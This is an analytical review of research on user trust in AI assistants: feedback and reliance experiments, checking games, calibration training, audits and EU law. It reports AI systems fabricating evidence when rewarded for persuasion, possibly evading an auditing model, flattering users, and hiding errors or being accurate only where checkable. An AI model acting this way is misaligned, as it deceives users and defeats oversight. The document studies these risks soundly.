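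In the fourth experiment, all participants received feedback, and some had a human adviser instead of an AI system. In the first conversation, before the advisers had a track record, the AI system persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, and the human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high, which leaves it little room to grow, and that people lose it when they see evidence of failure.

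People's opinions of the assistant were often more accurate than their behaviour. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong assistant rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most still followed its advice in the last conversation. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong, and thought it about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that somebody had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). A person who mistakes deception for incompetence might stop asking the assistant about physics but keep trusting it about everything else.

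The first three experiments used students at one American university, who earned nothing extra for being right. Five short conversations in one sitting are very different from months of use. The result without feedback comes only from these students, because the fourth experiment had no group without feedback.

### What people can tell from an answer

People noticed some of the falsehoods without any feedback. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with people who were getting no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it wasn't. But people who had resisted its false claims relied on it just as much in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

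This ability to detect falsehoods also depended on how confident people already were. Across all four experiments, telling the truth gave the assistant an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% sure of their answer, and about one point with people who were 50% sure. People usually consult a chatbot about things they don't know, which is when they are least able to detect falsehoods.

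*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge from the wording of an answer whether it is right. Participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. When they compared a right answer with a wrong one, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78% of the time, but people's estimates were higher for it only 59 to 60% of the time. Guessing would have achieved 50%, so the explanations left out at least some of the information about likely errors that the model's probabilities contained.

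People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. That result is less telling, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so anyone expecting an ordinary mixture would have guessed too high. The choice of questions explains less of why people failed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but long explanations (54%) didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones any better than the briefest did (57%). A system rewarded for being trusted could therefore gain trust by writing longer explanations.

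People were less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right, and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, probably because they knew too little to improve on the model's. All three models are now several generations old. Newer ones may express doubt more accurately, but rewarding them for gaining trust does little to encourage this unless users eventually find out which answers were wrong.

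Without feedback, people can also judge a system by whether it agrees with them. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Lu and Yin, which found that agreement strongly influences reliance when people have little information about a system's accuracy. This is reasonable if the person usually knows the answer. Suppose a user answers 80% of two-option questions correctly, and she and the assistant make their mistakes independently. An assistant that is right 90% of the time will agree with her on 74% of questions, and one that is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%. But if she is right only half the time, each assistant will agree with her on 50% of questions, so she can't use agreement to tell which is more accurate.

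Jones and colleagues removed this clue by choosing questions so that participants were wrong on half of the first four and the assistant disagreed with them on half. They note that people in two earlier studies learned without feedback how good an adviser was, partly from such clues. Their experiments may therefore understate what people can learn about a merely incompetent assistant. This does not apply to a sycophantic assistant, because it would agree with the user on every question. Cheng and colleagues also found that people trusted an assistant more when it took their side.

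### Feedback that arrives late or changes nothing

Even immediate feedback does not always change how reliable people say an AI system is. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, they gave exactly the same number as before.

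When people adjust their trust too little after a success or failure, much of the shortfall may come from rounding rather than stubbornness. Biswas and colleagues compare people with a simple rule for updating beliefs. Under that rule, a user who starts at 70%, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, should rise to 73% after a success and fall to 64% after a failure. Someone who thinks in round numbers could reasonably report 70% again after the success. On average, people's reports moved about half as far as the rule required, but the reports that changed moved nearly the full distance. People were also more likely to change their number when the result surprised them. A user with high trust should therefore react more to a failure than a doubtful user, provided she learns of it.

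Delayed feedback also makes it harder to work out what went wrong. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people command aircraft in a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. The score reflected a series of decisions, each of which changed the situation for the next. Participants changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one, but they often blamed the wrong adviser and withdrew their trust from it. The study had no group with immediate feedback, so it can't separate the effect of the delay from the effects of having two advisers and 30 seconds for each decision.

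None of these experiments compares immediate, delayed and absent feedback on the same task. Jones and colleagues come closest by comparing immediate feedback with none, but they discuss delay without testing it. The effect of immediate feedback is well supported, at least in short experiments, but the effect of delay is still mostly a plausible guess.

### When checking costs more than it saves

People don't have to wait for feedback, since they can check a system's work themselves. Whether they will depends partly on how much effort it takes. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model this as a repeated game between users and developers. They define trust as checking less often, which is closer to what others call reliance. A developer can build a safe system, which costs extra, or an unsafe one, which risks a penalty. Users can follow five strategies:

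- Always use the system and never check it.
- Never use it.
- Use it at first, check every round, and stop using it if the last check showed that it was unsafe.
- Do the same until the system has been safe several times in a row, then go on using it with only occasional checks.
- Check every round until the system has been unsafe several times in a row, then stop using it and look only occasionally for improvement.

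In their main example, a safe system is worth 4 points a round to the user, and an unsafe one does harm worth −0.8. The developer earns 4 points when somebody uses the system, pays 0.5 for safety, and otherwise pays a penalty of 0.1. The game lasts ten rounds, occasional checks happen a quarter of the time, and it takes three rounds to establish trust or distrust. If each check costs 0.5, the average payoffs per round are:

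| User's strategy | User, safe system | User, unsafe system | Developer, safe | Developer, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never use | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Check every round | 3.5 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Check less once it seems safe | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Check less once it seems unsafe | 3.5 | −0.32 | 3.5 | 0.39 |

An unsafe developer loses nearly all its income if every user checks, because users leave after one round, but it earns 0.4 more than a safe developer if nobody checks. When some users check and the rest always use the system, being unsafe pays only if more than about 89% never check. A minority who check can therefore protect everybody, but each of them would do better against a safe developer by leaving the checking to others.

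How soon users stop checking a system depends on how much each check lowers their payoff. If a check lowers it by 0.1, users who always use the system without checking do better than those who check less once it seems safe only if more than 93% of developers are safe. At 0.5, the threshold is 48%. At 1, checking is never worthwhile, because it lowers the payoff by more than the harm it prevents. In the simulations, developers stayed safe when this reduction was small, even though the penalty was smaller than the cost of safety. At 0.5, the population cycled as users relaxed, developers cut corners, and users became vigilant again. At 1, most users stopped checking, developers turned unsafe, and users then abandoned the technology.

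That collapse is a kind of correction, but a damaging one. Unsafe systems can stay in use permanently only if the penalty is lower than the cost of safety and the unsafe system is still better for the user than nothing. Suppose an unsafe system is worth 2 points to the user instead of −0.8. A user who never checks then gets 2 points a round, while one who checks every round and quits after the first bad result averages −0.3. Users have no reason to check, and the developer keeps its 0.4. A chatbot that is pleasant, often useful and sometimes badly wrong could stay in use this way even if its users suspected it was unreliable.

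The model leaves out competition, which would let dissatisfied users move to a safer product instead of going without. It also assumes that every check reveals the truth. For many questions people ask a chatbot, no practical check would do that, so the model is too optimistic in those cases.

### Errors that show at once, late or never

Trust is most likely to correct itself when errors appear quickly and are easy to trace. If a navigation app sends a driver down a closed road, she finds out within minutes and knows what to blame. In Ayoub and colleagues' driving simulator, drivers whose car missed half the hazards trusted it much less. Programmers also find out quickly when code won't run. But the type of error matters more than the type of task. The crew of the Royal Majesty didn't notice a navigation fault until the ship ran aground, and a program can run normally with a security hole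 in it.

Advice about savings, diet or a career may take years to prove wrong, and by then many other things have affected the result. If someone doesn't get a job, the chatbot's advice about their application may have been bad, or another candidate may have been better.

People may never find out that personal advice was wrong. Someone who follows a chatbot's suggestion to confront his brother won't learn what would have happened if he had apologised. Following the advice can even produce results that seem to support it. If he refuses to apologise and his brother stays angry, he may take that as confirmation that his brother was the unreasonable one.

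Hidden errors also change what a trust-seeking reward pays for. In Guo and Yang's model, someone who gives failures twice the weight of successes ends up with trust of 0.54 in a system that is right 70% of the time and 0.82 in one that is right 90% of the time. That assumes she sees every failure. If she notices only one in five of the first system's failures and counts the rest as successes, her trust in it settles at 0.89. Hiding errors has earned the system more trust than removing two thirds of them would have. (The one in five is invented, but in personal advice the real share could be lower.)

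### Findings that would favour each side

In a fair test, people would use assistants of different accuracy for months, on questions of their own choosing. Researchers would check the answers, perhaps with experts, but wouldn't tell the participants which were right. If people gradually relied less on the worse assistant, that would be good evidence for rewarding systems for trust, especially if it happened with questions about health or money as well as navigation. This could happen, because people in Jones and colleagues' experiments resisted some falsehoods unaided, and people might learn things over hundreds of conversations that they didn't learn over five.

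If people relied on a system just as much when it was unreliable, or relied more on answers that were longer, more flattering or more agreeable, the alignment researchers' warning would be much stronger. There is already a hint of this in Jones and colleagues' transcripts, where the assistant was more likely to persuade people in conversations in which it flattered them. This is only a correlation, and the assistant may sometimes have flattered people after they had already agreed.

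The most informative test of whether trust corrects itself would include an assistant that is accurate where users can check its answers and inaccurate where they can't. A system that had learned to protect its reputation would behave this way, and the card-playing robot in Yu and colleagues' simulation came close to it. If users carried their well-founded trust from questions they can check to questions they can't, long experience would make the problem worse. If they judged the assistant separately on the two kinds of question, a reward for trust would be safer than it now appears.

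## Whether a trust estimate can be used without becoming the target

People often don't notice when a system fails them, so a developer can't count on users to withdraw trust that it doesn't deserve. A developer who still wants to use a trust estimate needs a goal other than increasing trust. Choosing one is hard because goals that all sound sensible can favour different systems.

### Trust, calibration and reliability as goals

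Suppose a developer has built three versions of an assistant that answers two-option questions. Actual reliability is the share of answers it gets right, and perceived reliability is the share users think it gets right. (The figures are invented.)

| | Actual reliability | Perceived reliability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

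A developer who wants the most trust would release A, and one who wants the most reliable system would release B. One who wants the smallest gap would release C, which is the worst of the three but whose users know how bad it is.

Rewarding calibration alone can therefore reward a system for being predictably worse. B could close its gap by getting more answers wrong until it was only as good as people expected.

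Suppose users follow the assistant whenever they think it is more reliable than they are, and otherwise keep their own answers. The table shows how often their final answers are correct.

| | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who is right 65% of the time alone | 70% | 80% | 65% |
| User who is right 78% of the time alone | 70% | 78% | 78% |

Version A harms the better-informed user because she relies on its reputation and gives up answers that are right more often than its own. Version C makes no difference to either user. Version B does at least as well as the others for both, though the second user would be right 80% of the time if she knew how good it was. Calibration is therefore useful only alongside reliability. A developer could score each version by its reliability minus some multiple of its gap. B would score highest until the multiple passed 4, after which C would.

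*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about a model's confidence in its own answers. A model can get a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it says.

### Keeping the estimate out of the reward

One safeguard is to let a trust estimate influence what the system shows without ever rewarding the system for changing the estimate. Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant worked this way, but they didn't train it on the results, so we can't tell from their study whether the separation would last through training.

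Keeping the estimate out of the reward isn't enough if the reward still depends on approval. In the earlier example of polished answers, a system that could identify which users liked polish won more approval without getting any more answers right. A trust estimate could help it identify those users, even if the estimate itself wasn't rewarded. The reward must also not rise merely because someone believes the system more.

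The trust estimate can also become a target after training. If a company compares several versions of a system and releases the one that users trust most, it selects for trust even though no training run rewarded it.

### Rewarding verified outcomes

A developer can reward a model for answers that turn out to be right instead of rewarding it for being believed. Wen and colleagues got better results this way than by training on approval.

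The developer could also reward the system when users make correct final decisions, since a right answer is little use if nobody acts on it. But this also rewards persuasion. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and a user 65%, and neither can tell which questions the assistant will get wrong. The user makes the most correct decisions if she always follows the assistant, so the assistant is rewarded for anything that gets her to do so, including expressing false confidence. A developer who uses this reward therefore also needs a rule about how the system may influence users' decisions.

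### What happened when belief was the reward

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) tested both the danger of rewarding a listener's belief and several such rules. The researchers trained small language models, mainly with four and eight billion parameters, to act as prosecutors in cases from the 1674 to 1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor argued for three rounds, and after each round a second language model playing the juror estimated how likely the defendant was to be guilty.

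Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the total rise in that probability, whether or not the prosecutor's claims were true. Some prosecutors trained with a neutral juror, who started at 50%, and others with a stubborn one, who started at 10%.

Before training, the two models raised the stubborn juror's estimate by 49 and 37 percentage points. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. One prosecutor cited surveillance video from a public house, although the trial took place before such cameras existed.

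The juror's doubt seems to have encouraged the prosecutor to invent evidence. With the smaller model, 73% of games contained invented evidence after training with the neutral juror, and nearly all did after training with the stubborn one. This resembles what alignment researchers fear from a system that detects doubt. But separate prosecutors trained with each juror, so the result doesn't show one system noticing doubt and adjusting to it.

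Not all of the fabrication was deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether the invented claims about the case were true, the trained models were worse at spotting them than the untrained ones. Teaching the models to recognise fabrications worked almost perfectly but hardly changed how they argued.

#### How far the remedies worked

Wei and colleagues gave the models a list of 31 acceptable methods of persuasion and 11 forbidden ones, and trained some of them on examples of honest argument. Both measures helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued to reward only the juror's belief. A penalty for each forbidden method helped more, and combining it with the list and honest examples from a stronger model cut the number of forbidden methods per game by 72.1% for the smaller model and 60.5% for the larger.

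The prosecutors' effect on the juror also grew less, by 31% and 48.5%, compared with about 76% and 132% when belief was the only goal.

The 72% fall is a real improvement, but it is a fall in the number of different forbidden methods used in a game, not in the number of fabricated claims. A prosecutor who went from six fabricated claims to one would show no improvement on this measure. The penalty also reduced coercion, such as telling the juror what to conclude, more than it reduced fabrication and other distortions.

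A single language model played the juror, applied the penalty and audited the results, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to avoid detection by that model. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts, but they checked only 30 games. The juror was also told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, which made inventing evidence unusually effective. A real juror would be more suspicious, although many chatbot users are no better able than the model to check what they read.

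### Training a system to say how sure it is

A reward can safely depend on what a reader believes if it compares that belief with the truth. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) designed such a reward in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They call a language model linguistically calibrated for a reader if its text leads that reader to make calibrated forecasts. For example, 40% of the answers to which the reader gives a 40% chance should turn out to be right.

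In training, the model writes a paragraph on some topic. A simulated reader uses the paragraph to answer a related question, giving a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer:

$$R=\log f(\text{true answer})$$

If the assistant is 85% sure of its diagnosis and only one other diagnosis is possible, wording that leads the doctor to a forecast of 85% earns it an average reward of −0.42. If it sounds surer and leads her to 99%, the average falls to −0.70, because the small gain when it is right doesn't make up for the large loss when it is wrong. Statisticians call this kind of reward a proper scoring rule, meaning that the honest probability earns the best average score.

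The same rule ranks the three versions of the assistant sensibly, with B scoring −0.51, C −0.67 and A −0.76. It penalises A for its inflated reputation and C for knowing so little, without a separate reward for trust.

Before applying the reward, Band and colleagues had to teach their model to express doubt. They had it write many paragraphs on the same topic, then had another model summarise them and give each claim a confidence based on how often the claim appeared. Training the original model on these summaries taught it to use phrases such as "I am certain" and "I estimate a 30% chance".

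They trained Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model, on trivia questions. The finished model led readers to much better calibrated forecasts than a version rewarded only for correct answers, and it was at least as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers. With simulated readers, it also held for science questions and biographies, which the model hadn't been trained on. Readers' forecasts were about as well calibrated as with GPT-4, although GPT-4 got far more of the facts right.

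Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Band and colleagues point out that a model that is right 70% of the time and always claims to be 70% sure has a calibration error of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own model expressed a wide range of confidence levels, and its accuracy roughly matched them throughout.

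Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text, so the experiment doesn't show how a doubtful user would read the same paragraph. The reward also needs questions with known answers.

#### Later attempts

*ConfTuner* (2025) applies a proper scoring rule directly to statements such as "Confidence: 80%". Some models may not need retraining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of four models had calibration errors between 0.16 and 0.27. A statistical correction, fitted to each model's record on a set of questions, reduced the errors to between 0.005 and 0.032. The models' stated confidence contained useful information about their accuracy but was on the wrong scale.

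*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions often overstate their confidence, even when their stated confidence rises and falls with the probabilities they calculate internally. Asking a model to report those probabilities doesn't reliably fix this. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) offers a method for rewriting a model's answers so that their wording conveys the right level of confidence, but says that calibration in ordinary language is still "largely unsolved".

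### Adapting the evidence and nothing else

A designer can restrict what a trust estimate affects. The estimate might determine whether a doctor sees the guideline that supports a diagnosis or the symptoms that count against it, while the diagnosis, tone and stated confidence stay the same for everybody. This would rule out false reassurance and staged failures. An engineer can easily test the restriction by submitting the same question with different trust estimates and checking that the diagnosis and its stated confidence don't change.

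Two earlier studies support parts of this rule, but neither tested all of it. Srinivasan and Thomason's adaptive explanations were arguments that users could not necessarily check. Kim and colleagues showed clickable sources regardless of how much users trusted the system.

An instruction is a weak way to enforce honesty. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors were given a list of genuine evidence and told to be honest, but they still invented more evidence. A program that can display only items from a checked library could not invent a guideline. It could still mislead by choosing which items to show, so the designer might require it to always offer the best evidence on the other side too.

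### Auditing the gap

An auditor can ask a sample of users how likely they think a system's answers are to be right, then check how many are. Steyvers and colleagues ran similar experiments on how people read chatbot answers.

An audit should report the gap between trust and reliability separately for each kind of task, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose users think a system is right 80% of the time on every kind of question, but it is right 95% of the time when they can check its answers and 65% when they can't. If the two kinds are equally common, the average gap is zero, but users overestimate its reliability by 15 percentage points on the questions they can't check, where they most need protection. The audit should also report actual reliability, or developers could satisfy it with version C.

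Repeating the audit after each update would make it more useful. If perceived reliability rises while actual reliability stays the same, the update has probably made the system more convincing without making it better. The auditor could also apply Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust by giving some volunteers a worse version of the system and seeing whether their trust falls.

Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that audit should be linked to trust only because a good audit reveals who is and isn't trustworthy. Such an audit measures volunteers' trust in a system at intervals, and the system never receives the results. A developer could therefore find out whether people trust a system too much without building one that estimates trust.

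### The case for having no trust estimate

Some would go further and say that a system should not estimate its users' trust at all. The philosophical basis for this view comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. In *How to trust intelligently* (2013), O'Neill argues that sensible people don't simply want more trust. They want to trust those who are reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand, and to mistrust those who aren't. *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* gives the example of people who lost their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff because they trusted him too much.

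O'Neill adds that trust is something other people give, so nobody can rebuild it for them. A person or institution can only be trustworthy and provide usable evidence of it. In VoiceTube's transcript of the same talk, her example is a shop that lets her return socks without questions. In signalling theory's terms, the offer is a good sign because it would cost a shop with bad socks much more than a shop with good ones. The shop makes the same offer to everyone and doesn't need to know how far any customer trusts it.

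O'Neill's argument extends to trust-adaptive AI, though she wasn't discussing it. If the aim is for people to base their trust on good evidence, that evidence should depend on the system's reliability, which is the same whatever a particular user thinks of it. A system that changes its behaviour because of a user's trust treats that trust as something to manage. Even if this brings the user's trust to the right level, it may do so because the system steered them and not because they judged it well. Their trust would then be unwarranted under Jacovi and colleagues' causal test.

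The practical argument against estimating trust may be stronger. The estimates are often poor, so the benefits of acting on them are uncertain, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to treat a rising trust score as success. Never creating the score removes that temptation, whereas future managers could drop a rule against training on it.

#### Evidence about the developer

A trust score also leaves out much of what a user needs to judge. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue that users place trust in both the assistant and its developer. Trust in each has to concern both its competence and its alignment, meaning whether it serves the user's interests and values. They imagine a user who regards an assistant as a friend that books holidays to suit her tastes, while its designers have made it favour airlines and hotels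 that pay them. Her experience might be pleasant throughout, and she would have no way of finding out about this bias.

Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence from three sources. Developers should test how an assistant affects its users. They should also document how they work, including how they look for risks and what happens after release. Because developers have commercial interests, outside bodies such as regulators and auditors should check their claims. The more evidence users have, the less they need to trust. O'Neill similarly observes, in extracts from her 2002 Reith Lectures published by the University of Cambridge, that people don't need trust where they have proof.

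This argument is philosophical, and Manzini and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind and Google Research, didn't test it on users. It supports only part of the case against trust estimates. They recommend studying users through experiments, surveys and monitoring, which could include measuring their trust. But they also warn that companies could use research on trust to design assistants that people trust when they shouldn't.

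#### An assistant that declines to advise

In *Trust by Design*, Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026) tried to prevent overtrust by limiting what an assistant does, without having it estimate trust. Their agent, CASELy, is meant to help students reflect on social and emotional problems. A student first writes about how they would handle a realistic situation at university. The agent then asks one open question at a time, based only on what the student has written, and refuses to give advice or interpretations.

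In the pilot study, three students talked with the agent and a fourth used the system without the conversation. The first three averaged 1.50 on a user-experience questionnaire, and the fourth averaged 0. Hassan and colleagues conclude that limits of this kind can achieve appropriate reliance. The study can't support that conclusion, because it had only one person in the comparison group and measured how much students liked the experience, not whether their trust matched what the system could do.

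The interviews aren't clearly favourable either. One student said the agent tells users they are thinking correctly whether they are or not. Hassan and colleagues list this comment as evidence that the agent avoids flattery, but it sounds more like a description of sycophancy. The wider system also scored the students' answers and suggested exercises, so it was more authoritative than the conversation.

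The idea may still be worth testing properly where the aim is to help people reflect. It is of little use to a doctor who needs a second opinion, because an assistant that never gives a diagnosis can't correct a mistaken one.

### Fitting evidence to the reader

Defenders of trust estimates can reply that evidence only helps people who can use it. A clinical guideline may be enough evidence for a doctor but mean nothing to her patient. Manzini and colleagues themselves say that documents written for regulators and experts have to reach the public in a form they can use. Band and colleagues define calibration relative to a particular reader for a similar reason. If one person takes "fairly sure" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 85%, the same sentence can't be calibrated for both, so some adaptation to the reader seems unavoidable.

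This reply is right about readers, but it doesn't show that a system needs to know how far they trust it. The system could instead adapt to what someone knows, which words they understand and what they can check. It could also ask whether they want the guideline or a summary. It could do all this without learning whose judgement it could most easily sway, although a detailed enough profile of a user's knowledge might come close to revealing that.

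The best evidence for using a trust estimate is still Srinivasan and Thomason's finding that explanations worked better when they appeared only at low or high trust than when they appeared every time. Without any trust estimate, an assistant would lose some of that benefit unless it could get it another way. It might show reasons against its recommendation whenever its own confidence is low, or put a button marked "Why might this be wrong?" under every answer. If either worked as well as adapting to trust, there would be little reason to estimate trust.

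Even if neither did, the finding would support only a limited use. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, users rated their own trust and could see what the assistant was responding to. Users can do neither when a chatbot infers their trust from months of conversation without telling them.

### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, already bans some of what critics of trust estimates fear. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

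Because the ban covers effects as well as aims, a company could break it without intending any harm. It would probably cover a chatbot that learned to talk recovering addicts back into using drugs, but not flattery that makes someone a little less willing to apologise, because that harm is too small. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Gullibility isn't on that list, so a system that targeted gullible users would usually have to fall under the first ban to be prohibited.

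The Act also regulates emotion recognition, which it defines as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data produced by technical processing of their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings additional duties, and requires organisations that use it to tell the people exposed to it.

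Researchers have tried to sense trust from brain activity, skin conductance and heart rate, which are clearly data of this kind, and from eye movements and voice, which probably are too. It is less clear whether trust counts as an emotion. The Act's examples of emotions include anger, embarrassment and satisfaction, but not trust, which Lee and See define as an attitude. The argument that trust is not an emotion would be weaker for a detector that works by picking up anxiety, as Akash and colleagues' may have done. A detector that predicts when a driver is about to take over seems to infer an intention, which the Act's definition also covers. The safety exception might allow such a detector for bus drivers, but it is unlikely to allow one meant to make office staff more willing to use a chatbot.

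The words of a chat message, a trust rating from 0 to 10 and a decision to override a robot are not biometric data in this sense. The rules on emotion recognition therefore cover many of the laboratory sensors but not the text-based estimates that a chatbot is most likely to use. For protection against misuse of those estimates, users have to rely on the bans on manipulation and exploitation, which apply only when there is significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.
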